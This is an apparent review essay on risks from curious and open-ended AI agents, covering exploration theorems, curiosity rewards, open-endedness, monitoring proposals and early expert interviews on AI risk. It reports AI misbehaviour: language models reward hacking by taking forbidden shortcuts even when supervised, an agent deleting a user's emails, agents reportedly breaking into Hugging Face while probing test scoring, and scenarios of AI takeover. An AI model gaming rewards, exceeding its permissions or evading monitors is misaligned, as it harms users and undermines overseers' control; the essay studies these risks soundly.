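Schmidhuber had set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one kind of very thorough explorer is bound to end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their theorem drops an assumption made in much of reinforcement learning theory, that an agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

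It applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that in the long run they do as well as anyone could from the situation they are in. Let h be the agent's history so far, Vπ(h) the future reward it can expect from its own policy, and V*(h) the most that any policy could expect. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewards in the distant future count for less. In the strong version of the definition, the gap must disappear as the history grows:

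V*(h) − Vπ(h) → 0 with probability 1

The weak version requires only that the average gap disappears. In both versions, past mistakes don't count against the agent, so one stuck at the bottom of a pit still qualifies, because no agent could do better from there. But the agent has to meet the standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so it has to keep trying everything.

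To see why, suppose an agent tries something 1,000 times, gets nothing, and never tries it again. Another possible environment behaves the same way for the first 1,000 attempts, but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent tries again. The agent could not tell the two environments apart, so it would give up in the second one too and miss the maximum. To keep the guarantee, it must try again, and the same argument applies after any number of attempts. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that already had this would have nothing to gain by exploring.

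If the agent keeps trying something that has at least a probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears. Cohen and colleagues count that as incapacitation, because an advanced machine in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it ran out of ways to destroy itself.

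A choice between two levers illustrates the problem. Lever A is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Lever B gives no reward, and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The best policy is to always pull A, but the agent cannot rule out that B will give a reward of 1 forever, starting with the next pull, so it has to keep trying B. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls of B and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If B only knocked the agent over and it could get up again, the agent would lose some reward on those pulls but suffer no lasting damage.

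The theorem does not show how long the agent will survive. The agent can pull B more and more rarely, as long as it never stops. If it pulls B with probability 1/t at step t, it can expect to have pulled it only about 14 times after a million steps, and it has an 87% chance of surviving that long. Even after a trillion steps, its chance of survival is about 75%. This simple schedule would miss very rare features of some environments, so an agent with the full guarantee would need a more elaborate one. But the example shows that a result about infinite time may be of little use for predicting the next ten years.

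The theorem applies more widely than its title suggests. It covers any event that would show up in the agent's record of what it did and observed, provided the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause the event. For example, if lever B had a 1% chance of destroying a town's water supply, the agent would sooner or later destroy it, unless something took away the opportunity. Confining or supervising a machine takes away such opportunities, so the theorem is a reason to keep some control over any agent that explores this thoroughly.

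A curious agent that weighs probabilities can decide that it has explored enough. Suppose it believes there is a one in 1,000 chance that the next pull of B will give a reward of 1 forever. The expected gain is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, while the expected loss from the risk of destruction is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so it leaves B alone. AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, can stop exploring for this reason, and it lacks the guarantee. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he would never know.

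An agent driven by learning progress should also lose interest in lever B once it knows the odds, because it has nothing left to learn. But learning from experience that an event happens on 1% of pulls takes hundreds of pulls, and by then the event has probably happened. Two of the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss do much of their exploring in bursts of information-seeking, so the theorem can also apply to curious agents.

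Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. The researchers proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that it needs the mentor less and less.

Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. A trapped agent lost 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, although it handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps.

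This result depends on a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disasters. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so it can still cause a disaster when acting on what it has learned. Cohen and colleagues compared the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child can recover from most mistakes. They suggested that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting". This is much closer to Kompella's advice about putting the pistol out of reach than to leaving curious agents alone.

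### Curiosity rewards in language models

Researchers have also begun to use curiosity to train language models. A model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning gets a reward for correct answers, and it often settles too early on one way of solving problems. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for answers to which the model gave a low probability. Some versions also rewarded disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer was going. The researchers reported a gain of about three points on difficult competition problems.

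Dai and colleagues recognised that a model could collect the first bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so they capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward and typically reduced its weight as training went on. With a cap of one third, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.33 and a wrong answer worth −1 can earn at most −0.67, so a novel wrong answer never scores higher than an ordinary correct one. Curiosity this weak and temporary should give a model little reason to seek power. But the cap relies on a program that can check each answer, and nobody has such a program for most of what an AI agent might do on the internet.

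Curiosity can also make a system more careful. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that is unsure how to use an unfamiliar phone app looks up information about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns the curiosity reward into a penalty. When a language model writes several answers and a scoring program picks the best, some answers win by exploiting faults in the scoring. The method measures how unfamiliar each answer is, much as random network distillation does, and lowers its score accordingly. As a result, fewer bad answers won.

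Evidence on whether a curiosity reward makes a language model behave less safely is hard to find, and the closest experiments test other things. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in small grid worlds and compared each model's reward with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. It averaged 28 points of reward but only 13 on the hidden score.

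Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward, and the gap grew. They blamed too little exploration, because the models settled on a habit that earned reward before discovering the safe alternative. This is a point in favour of curiosity, which might have led the models to that alternative. However, neither prompts to explore nor a standard method for making the models' choices more varied solved the problem. Neither is a curiosity reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would help.

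In another of their results, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 got an excellent hidden score in a world that tests whether an agent resists interruption, because it mistook the tile that shut it down for something to collect and walked straight onto it. A curious agent that doesn't tamper with its off switch may also have failed to understand what the switch does.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 language models for curiosity, which they defined as exploring beyond the assigned task or the limits of what the model may do. They counted it as one of five motives that could lead a model away from what people want. Their overall risk score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulated dangerous situations. But curiosity is only one of 13 components of that score, so the correlation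 does not show that curious models failed more often. They also studied the behaviour of finished models and did not test the effect of a curiosity reward.

In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. This does not show that OpenAI had trained them with a curiosity reward, and an agent that only wanted a high score would also have a reason to study the scoring.

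## Are open-ended learners harder to control, and how could they be steered?

Some researchers who build open-ended AI systems have warned that these systems may be unusually hard to control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares two ways of searching for a good AI system. In a directed search, the designer chooses a measure of success, such as the share of pictures a program labels correctly, and the computer keeps adjusting the program to raise it. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that encourage variety and invention, and hopes that something valuable will appear. Clune and Lehman had helped to build one such search, POET, which generates obstacle courses and trains simulated agents to cross them. POET also moves agents between courses, which lets some of them master courses that are too hard to learn directly.

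### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that people might loosely call a system's goal:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants. It usually includes the wish that nobody gets hurt, even if the designer never writes that down.
- The explicit incentive is the pressure that the algorithm actually applies.
- The agent's incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if they are able to learn for themselves.

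Their example is biological evolution, which they treat as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent or beneficial, yet it produced humans. Humans do not try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food and sex because these desires helped their ancestors reproduce, and the desires persist when circumstances change. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people have sex without having children.

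The same scheme fits a robot that learns from curiosity:

| Level | Evolution | A curious household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Beneficial general intelligence | A robot that can help with any chore and harms nobody |
| Explicit incentive | Survival and reproduction | Learning progress |
| Agent's incentives | Hunger, sexual desire | Habits that brought learning progress in training, such as opening closed doors |

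Directed search can go wrong between the first two levels as well. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt and might puncture its bag to collect the same dirt again. But the vacuum cleaner's designer at least tried to describe a clean floor, while the designer of an open-ended search guesses which creative pressures will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to an organisation that distributes research money, or to the regulator of an economy, who can change the rules but has to wait and see what people do with them.

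This indirectness is their main reason for thinking open-ended search may be harder to control. In their supporting examples from ecology, cane toads released in Australia did great damage without reducing the problem they were supposed to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". But people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made, as breeders did when they produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. The breeders, however, had two advantages that nobody had with the toads once they had spread: they could see which foxes were tame, and they decided which ones would breed.

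### When an agent outgrows its incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues argue against trying to make all three levels match, because they think "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from humanity having gone beyond what evolution selected for. Evolution favoured reason because it helped people to reproduce, but people then used it to question their own desires and to build institutions with other aims. A society organised only to maximise reproduction would discard love, justice and intellectual life as inefficient.

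Applied to AI, this means an agent that always stuck to a crude incentive, such as a very capable machine that maximised only learning progress, could be worse than one that outgrew it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore see a tension between open-ended search and the usual approach in AI safety, which tries to give an AI the right objective and keep that objective fixed.

Their argument is weak because people judge the departure from what evolution selected for by human values, so they naturally approve of where it led. If evolution were a designer that wanted descendants, it would regard birth control as a failure. The people who build an AI are in evolution's position, and they have no similar reason to expect to like what their machines come to value.

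Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the prospects for good behaviour are better if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is true, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same judgements as people. Philosophers still dispute moral realism. Even if it is true, an agent could work out that an action is wrong and do it anyway, so its designers would need some further reason to expect it to behave well.

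### What makes a system open-ended?

Judging whether open-ended systems are harder to control requires a definition of open-endedness. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) define it by novelty and learnability. Both depend on an observer who watches the system's outputs, which the researchers call artifacts, and tries to predict the next ones. Artifacts can be designs, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent.

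Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the artifacts up to number t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ that the same observer would predict less well:

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if studying more of the past always helps. For any t < t′ < T:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E stands for the expected value, which averages over chance. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the idea with a student who follows the work of a research laboratory. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

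| Papers the student has read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow from left to right because later papers go further beyond what the student knows, and they shrink from top to bottom because each paper helps explain the ones that follow. If both patterns continue, the laboratory is open-ended for this student.

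A television showing random noise is not open-ended. Once a viewer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, no later pattern is harder to predict than any other, so there is no more novelty. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, there is always novelty, but past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. Hughes and colleagues also exclude language models trained on a fixed collection of data, because an observer who could model that collection would eventually stop being surprised.

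The definition resembles Schmidhuber's idea of interesting data, and Hughes and colleagues restate it in terms of compression in an appendix. But a curiosity reward measures what the agent learns, while their definition measures what an observer learns from the agent. A curious machine could therefore keep earning reward long after people had lost track of what it was doing. It would no longer be open-ended for those people, because its outputs would no longer be learnable to them.

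Hughes and colleagues treat this as a matter of safety as well as definition. People cannot supervise a system unless they understand at least part of what it creates. They argue that human observers should take priority over other possible observers, and that researchers should not aim to build powerful systems that people can't understand. But they also argue that any superhuman AI will have to be open-ended, so in their view avoiding open-ended systems would mean giving up on superhuman AI.

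### Does unpredictable mean dangerous?

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the most direct case for caution. It adopts the same definition and applies it to safety inspectors. An inspector who studies an open-ended system in January and then stops is like the student in the top row of the table. Some of what the system produces later will always be harder for her to predict than anything she has considered so far.

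They then add a measure of harm. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and let Mₜ be what the inspector knows at time t. Her estimate of the risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[ h(A) | Mₜ ]

She accepts an artifact if this estimate is no higher than some limit ε. Certification fails over time if there is an artifact at time t′ and another at a later time t* such that

Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(A at t*) > ε

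Suppose the limit is 0.01. The inspector puts the risk of the tenth artifact at 0.002, so she approves the system. If the risk of the fiftieth is 0.04, her approval of the tenth did not show that later artifacts would stay within the limit. The formula describes a fairly easy case, because it assumes that what she knew in January would be enough to recognise the fiftieth artifact as risky. It would be worse if she wrongly rated that artifact at 0.002 too. Such mistakes become more likely as the system moves away from what she has studied.

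None of this shows that a harmful artifact will ever appear. Novelty concerns prediction errors, and a system could surprise people forever without hurting anyone, in which case h would always be zero. Sheth and colleagues similarly note that their matching formula for alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, shows that a system can be hard to predict and still be safe. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept discovering strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But each move only put a stone on one of the board's 361 points, so people knew it would be harmless without having to predict it. They could also predict the result they cared about, that AlphaGo would probably win.

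Novelty weakens one common way of establishing safety, which is to test a sample of a system's outputs. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 randomly chosen outputs of an unchanging system and finds none that are harmful. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its outputs are harmful, because a system with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that future outputs will resemble the sample. In an open-ended system they will not, so she needs another reason for confidence, such as limits on what the system can do, like those set by the rules of Go.

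Those rules limit what AlphaGo can do, but limiting a system's actions does not necessarily limit what it can discover. A program that only writes mathematical proofs still has an unlimited number of possible theorems to explore. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, most of them perhaps harmless, but one of which makes it possible to create a dangerous biological agent. Restricting such a system to text would not remove the danger, because somebody could act on what it wrote. Unpredictability is therefore a serious safety problem when harmful outputs are possible and nobody can reliably recognise them before they have an effect.

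Sheth and colleagues also cite reports of software agents going wrong. In one, an agent's working memory filled up, and it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. The account is second-hand, and the agent was carrying out an assigned task, not looking for novelty. The incident is a reason to worry about agents that forget their instructions during long tasks, but it is only weak evidence about open-ended learning.

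They go further and claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They do not prove this, and it is probably too strong. For instance, a better automatic checker could make a search faster and safer without making its results less original.

But a real conflict arises whenever people have to inspect the results themselves. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to discover a better rule for packing items into bins. If checking each result took one minute, a person would need almost two years without sleep to check them all. Sheth and colleagues propose that lightweight automatic monitors check everything and pass on only the suspicious cases. If a monitor passed on one result in 1,000, the person would have less than 17 hours of work. But the system would eventually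 produce things unlike anything the monitor had learned to recognise. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose letting the monitors keep learning too, which means that people would have to check that the monitors still worked.

### Keeping the search in a limited world

One simple way to steer an open-ended learner might be to let it explore only where it can do no harm, as in Go. Varun Raj Kompella similarly advises limiting the environment rather than the curiosity.

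Agents can learn a great deal inside such limits. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and it gradually learned to solve tasks it had never seen. According to Hughes and colleagues, though, novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attributed this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and expected POET to level off as well once its agents could cross every kind of terrain it can generate. Limiting the world for safety therefore means that the learning eventually stops being open-ended.

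This gives researchers a reason to keep enlarging the world. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as an environment because it is rich, always growing and relevant to people. The same qualities would give an agent far more opportunities to affect people than it has in AdA's world. AdA and POET showed how much an agent can learn in a simulation, but they did not test whether a capable agent would stay in one.

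An agent that has learned safely in a simulation eventually has to leave it to do anything useful in the world. Ecoffet and colleagues thought many of the near-term risks would arise here, since the real world always differs from the simulated one. Testing on physical robots is slow and expensive, so they suggested training agents in a crude simulation and then testing them in a more accurate one. This could reveal agents that fail when conditions change slightly, but only for differences that the makers of the more accurate simulation had thought of.

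They also proposed a harder test for the search itself. A program would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall, so it would have to recognise a crash before causing it. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent should explore only within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. That works if similar actions have similar consequences, as they often do when a robot moves its arm a little further. But it works badly in a car, where moving a foot a few centimetres can mean pressing the accelerator instead of the brake.

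### Giving the robot a purpose

Another approach is to change the robot's interests rather than its environment. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, point out that a robot guided only by intrinsic motivation might search a person's bag, break fragile objects, enter a forbidden room or waste time on things nobody needs. They propose giving the robot a purpose, meaning anything its designer or user wants from it.

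In this framework, a person has a purpose, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot has its own version of that purpose, called a desire, which it turns into particular goals in each new place. In one kitchen, the goals might be to put bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case, and in another, to put apples in the pot and pears on the plate. The robot still explores and learns by itself, but the desire directs its attention to fruit and containers.

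Baldassarre and colleagues call a robot's desire a need if the designer builds it in permanently, and a mission if the robot learns it from its user. They suggest building in ethical limits as high-priority needs. The robot multiplies the value of each desire by its priority, so a large enough benefit elsewhere might still outweigh an ethical limit unless the designer makes the limit absolute. Designers can also build in needs for a charged battery and an undamaged body, which would give the robot an explicit reason to protect itself.

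An imaginary robot that likes to see people smile illustrates the framework. Its user gives it the mission of visiting people during the day, with a reward of 1 for each visit. The robot also visits people at night, when they are asleep, because nothing in its mission discourages this. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for visits at night and a reward of 1 for recharging at night. A robot that both visits people and recharges at night now scores −10 + 1 = −9.

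This is a thought experiment. Baldassarre and colleagues have the robot behave the same way before and after the change to show how its score differs, not to show that a real robot would learn to stay away. The story does show a practical difficulty, because the user discovered the night visits only by seeing them happen and then wrote a rule against them. Adding rules after a problem appears is reasonable for a robot that wakes people up, but not for one whose first mistake could be fatal.

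Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, turned part of the idea into a program. They used a simulated robot arm on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. A user could tell the robot, for example, to learn to manipulate blue objects. A language model then picked the relevant objects from a list of those the camera had detected, and the program started the arm near one of them.

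The robot's reward was the sum of three parts with equal weight:

- a curiosity reward, which was larger when several predictors disagreed about what an action would do;
- a reward of 1 when the gripper was within 15 centimetres of a relevant object;
- a reward of 1 when the robot had lifted a relevant object by at least 5 centimetres.

Cartoni and colleagues then tested the robot on 24 goals they had not given it during training. It did better than two curious robots without a purpose at handling the cube that matched its purpose. It also learned to put that cube into the correct box, which the other two had not begun to learn. But it lost some ability on tasks unrelated to its purpose. These results come from only three training runs for each purpose, compared with nine for one rival method.

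The experiment is encouraging about usefulness, but it did not test safety. The robot was allowed to touch the red cube, which was only a distraction, and lost nothing by doing so. A robot that spends most of its time on blue cubes may still occasionally knock over a red one, and if that object were a vase, one knock would be enough to break it. The robot also relied on the language model to choose the right objects. Blue objects are easy to identify, but an instruction such as "learn to look after the children's things" would leave much more room for error.

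The general form of this difficulty is how to make sure that the robot's desire matches the person's purpose, and Baldassarre and colleagues list it among the problems their framework leaves open. They note that a person and a robot may use the same sentence but connect it with different things in the world. Both papers belong to PILLAR-Robots, a European Union project. The project plans to build and validate demonstrators, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, so there may be more realistic tests.

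### Teaching an agent that sets its own goals

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer has also worked on steering. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with five other researchers, begins with a hypothetical agent that decides everything for itself, without regard for people's needs or for ethics. It says such an agent would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". This is a much plainer statement about the limits of autonomy than anything in the papers on the robot dog, and it rejects the view that such agents should be left to themselves.

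Some researchers want an agent that chooses its own goals but accepts suggestions about which goals to choose. They base this on guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult occasionally steps in. They contrast it with direct instruction, where the adult sets every step, and with free play, where the adult sets none. The comparison with child-rearing has limits, but here it leads to testable designs.

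In one of these, called IMAGINE, an agent moves around a simulated playground while a tutor program describes some of the things the agent does. If the tutor describes the agent grasping a red rose, the agent adds grasping red roses to its possible goals and learns to recognise when it has succeeded. It can also recombine words from different descriptions to invent goals the tutor never mentioned. The tutor gives no instructions, but it influences the agent by choosing what to describe. The agent's ability to invent goals makes it creative but also harder to predict.

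DECSTR, a second agent, stacks blocks. It represents its goals as relations between blocks, such as one being close to another, so a short sentence from a tutor can fit many arrangements. The agent chooses whichever is convenient. This flexibility is useful as long as the tutor would accept every arrangement that fits the sentence.

GANGSTR, an agent that works with five blocks, gives the tutor more influence. The agent keeps a map of the arrangements it has discovered, and the tutor has a copy. The tutor first proposes an arrangement at the edge of the map, such as a stack of two. If the agent succeeds, the tutor proposes one a move further, such as a stack of three, and the agent can later practise both by itself. Sigaud and colleagues report that when the tutor's share of goal-setting during training was varied from none to all, a moderate share worked best.

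The agent learned better with some guidance than with complete freedom, which suggests that guidance doesn't always spoil curiosity. But the experiment measured how well the agent learned to arrange blocks, not how safely it behaved, and the best amount of guidance for learning may be too little for safety. The tutor also only added goals and never told the agent to leave something alone. None of the 19 properties on the researchers' checklist for teachable agents is about stopping on command or obeying a prohibition.

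GANGSTR currently pursues the tutor's goal as soon as it receives it. Sigaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic and want future agents to weigh the tutor's goals against their own, so that some agents, like some children, would be more teachable than others. Such an agent might learn more and be more interesting to psychologists, but it could also refuse the tutor's goals. Refusal hardly matters when an agent only arranges blocks, but if an agent could do damage, its designers would want it to obey at least some instructions, such as an order to stop, whatever its own goals.

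### Explaining the world without acting in it

All of these proposals keep the agent and try to influence what it does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed doing without the agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations but would not act in it to achieve goals of its own.

It would have two main parts. One would produce theories that could explain the data, with a probability for each. The other would use the theories to answer questions. Suppose that somebody asks whether a new chemical would kill the fish in a lake. A theory with a probability of 0.7 puts the chance at 1%, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.3 puts it at 40%. The system would answer

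0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127

or about 13%. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have answered 1%. Keeping the less likely theory in the calculation makes the answer more cautious.

Because the two theories disagree sharply, a knowledge-seeking agent would have reason to pour the chemical into the lake, just as it might cut off a town's water supply to study the town. The Scientist AI could tell people that the experiment would be informative but might kill the fish, and leave the decision to them. Bengio and colleagues also suggested using it as a guard for other AI systems. If an agent proposed releasing the chemical and the limit on the risk of serious harm was 1%, the guard would refuse.

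The 2025 paper is a proposal and research plan, and does not report a test of a complete system. The guard's reliability would also depend on its theories. If none of them included how the chemical kills fish, the system could report a low risk with high confidence.

The proposal gives up the system's ability to act on a question and learn from the result. People would have to choose the experiments and carry them out, or at least approve them, which could be much slower than letting a machine run its own laboratory. A company could easily remove this delay by connecting the system to a robot and telling the robot to perform whichever experiment the system rated as most informative. The combination would again be a curious agent, with a better understanding of the world than any that Schmidhuber or Oudeyer has built.

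## What did other researchers of the time say about the risk?

Several of the most detailed warnings about curious and open-ended machines date from 2020 or later, too late to have influenced the robot dog or Schmidhuber's early forecasts. It is fairer to compare the curiosity researchers' views with those of their colleagues around 2011, when the blogger Alexander Kruel began emailing scientists about the risk from AI.

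### Kruel's interviews

According to Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), Kruel published his interviews between 2011 and 2013 (XiXiDu was Kruel's username on the web forum LessWrong). Most respondents worked on AI, but they also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Kruel published no answers from Oudeyer, Kaplan or Barto.

The final list had six questions. Kruel asked when AI would match people at science and engineering, how hard it would then be to build something much better, and whether people would always have a role in research. He also asked how likely it was that such an AI would make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how important it was to study the risks before trying to build one. His last question was how likely an AI would be to wipe out humanity within 100 years if somebody created one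 that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* finds that most of the 37 respondents seem to have thought extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer put the chance below 1%, Tim Finin at 0.001 and Peter Gacs near 1%. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." J. Storrs Hall could imagine it only if some military built an AI into a doomsday device. Among the replies that AI Impacts picked out, a selection it calls arbitrary, Michael Dyer's was the exception. He was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

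Twenty of these researchers gave a full set of dates for human-level AI, and their median estimate was a 50% chance by 2035. Many respondents therefore expected it within about 25 years but still saw little danger of extinction.

Even a 1% chance of extinction is a serious risk. No city would open a bridge that had a 1% chance of killing all its residents. Someone who answered "near 1%" could have thought extinction implausible and still called for far more safety research.

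Kruel changed the wording of his question between respondents, which makes the answers hard to compare. He asked Schmidhuber how likely it was that badly done AI would wipe people out. In the final version, he told respondents to assume that somebody had already built the dangerous kind of AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will ever build it, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. She should answer 2.5% to the question Schmidhuber received and 50% to the final one. Some respondents who gave low answers may therefore have doubted that such an AI would ever exist, rather than believed that it would be harmless. Paul Cohen, who answered "From where I sit today, near zero", could have meant either.

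An editor of *Interview series on risks from AI*, LessWrong's reference page about the interviews, called the project "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out". A later edit removed the insult and added that Kruel had asked LessWrong's readers to improve the questions before he started.

### The people who did not answer

A bigger problem is that the sample contains only people who were willing to reply publicly. In a note beneath Schmidhuber's answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel wrote that most of the experts he had contacted so far had not responded, and that a few had replied but asked him not to publish their replies.

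So many people did not reply to Kruel that the whole group he wrote to could have held almost any mix of views. Suppose that he had written to 100 people, that 37 replied, and that seven of those were worried. The true share of worried people could then be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 63 were worried, to 70%, if all of them were. It is also unclear which way the missing replies biased the result. Researchers might have ignored the email because they thought the subject silly, or because they were worried but feared looking foolish.

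Kruel paraphrased four of the private replies. One expert thought the people worrying about superintelligence were intelligent but naive about how human thinking works. Another complained that some people held much stronger opinions than the evidence justified. A third feared that people would lose their mental abilities by relying on AI, as they were already forgetting how to navigate because of GPS. Only the fourth said the risk had to be taken seriously. This expert said an AI could in principle take over the world, but thought humanity was much more likely to destroy itself by other means first.

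Kristinn Thórisson's Icelandic institute, IIIM, said in a notice titled *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that his interview and John Laird's had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI".

Some researchers had arguments for being calm about the risk. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises several that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, later collected against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves faster and faster. One is that speed alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog that thought a million times faster would still lose at chess to a decent human player. Walsh also questioned why rapid self-improvement should begin at human-level intelligence. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but a machine could also become dangerous gradually.

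When Kruel asked how the AI community viewed the risks, Schmidhuber wrote that some were interested, but that "most don't think it's relevant right now". His own attitude was not unusual among Kruel's respondents, but people who had worked with him were more pessimistic.

### Shane Legg

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He was trying to build general AI himself when he answered Kruel in 2011. He called it "my number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered pathogen a close second.

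In remarks that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reprinted in 2017, Legg told Kruel that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. Asked about the chance of it happening within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged human suffering unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently".

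Asked a similar question, Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months". Legg could have agreed, since he gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. Unlike Schmidhuber, Legg went on to say what might happen once such an AI existed.

Schmidhuber and Legg also disagreed about speed. Schmidhuber expected a leap within hours or days. Legg, who was much less sure, expected a team of people to do the first part of the work and said that self-improvement after that "could be very fast, could be impossible". Schmidhuber was the less alarmed of the two, although the sudden leap he expected would leave people almost no time to correct a mistake.

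Neither Legg nor Schmidhuber thought that researchers could simply prove an AI friendly before building it. Legg called this a "chicken and egg issue", since it is hard to make something safe before anyone knows how it will work. More knowledge could solve that problem, but the one Schmidhuber described was permanent, because he expected users to give self-improving AIs whatever goals they liked.

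Legg was worried before Kruel wrote to him. On 31 October 2009, four weeks after Schmidhuber's talk in New York, Legg spoke to an audience of 50 in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reports that the last of Legg's 43 slides presented a vision of the early 2020s called "the Halloween Scenario".

Legg still thought it right to keep building AI. By January 2017 he was also leading DeepMind's work on AI safety, which included a "big red button" for switching off machines that misbehave. That December, Schmidhuber told The Hindu that his students had heavily shaped DeepMind, and named Legg as a former member of his lab. The interviewer did not ask about Legg's view of the danger, and Schmidhuber did not mention it when he argued that people would not go extinct.

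### Marcus Hutter

Hutter, who designed the ideal agent AIXI, had also worked closely with Schmidhuber, and one of Schmidhuber's Swiss research grants had supported his work. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) started from assumptions much like Schmidhuber's. Both expected many AIs with different goals to compete for resources, but Hutter also described how this competition would look to people outside it.

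He distinguished two ways a society of intelligent programs could gain computing power. In an "inward explosion", it would turn the same amount of matter into better computers. In an "outward explosion", the computers would stay equally efficient but take up more matter, so ten doublings of computing power would need about 1,000 times as much matter.

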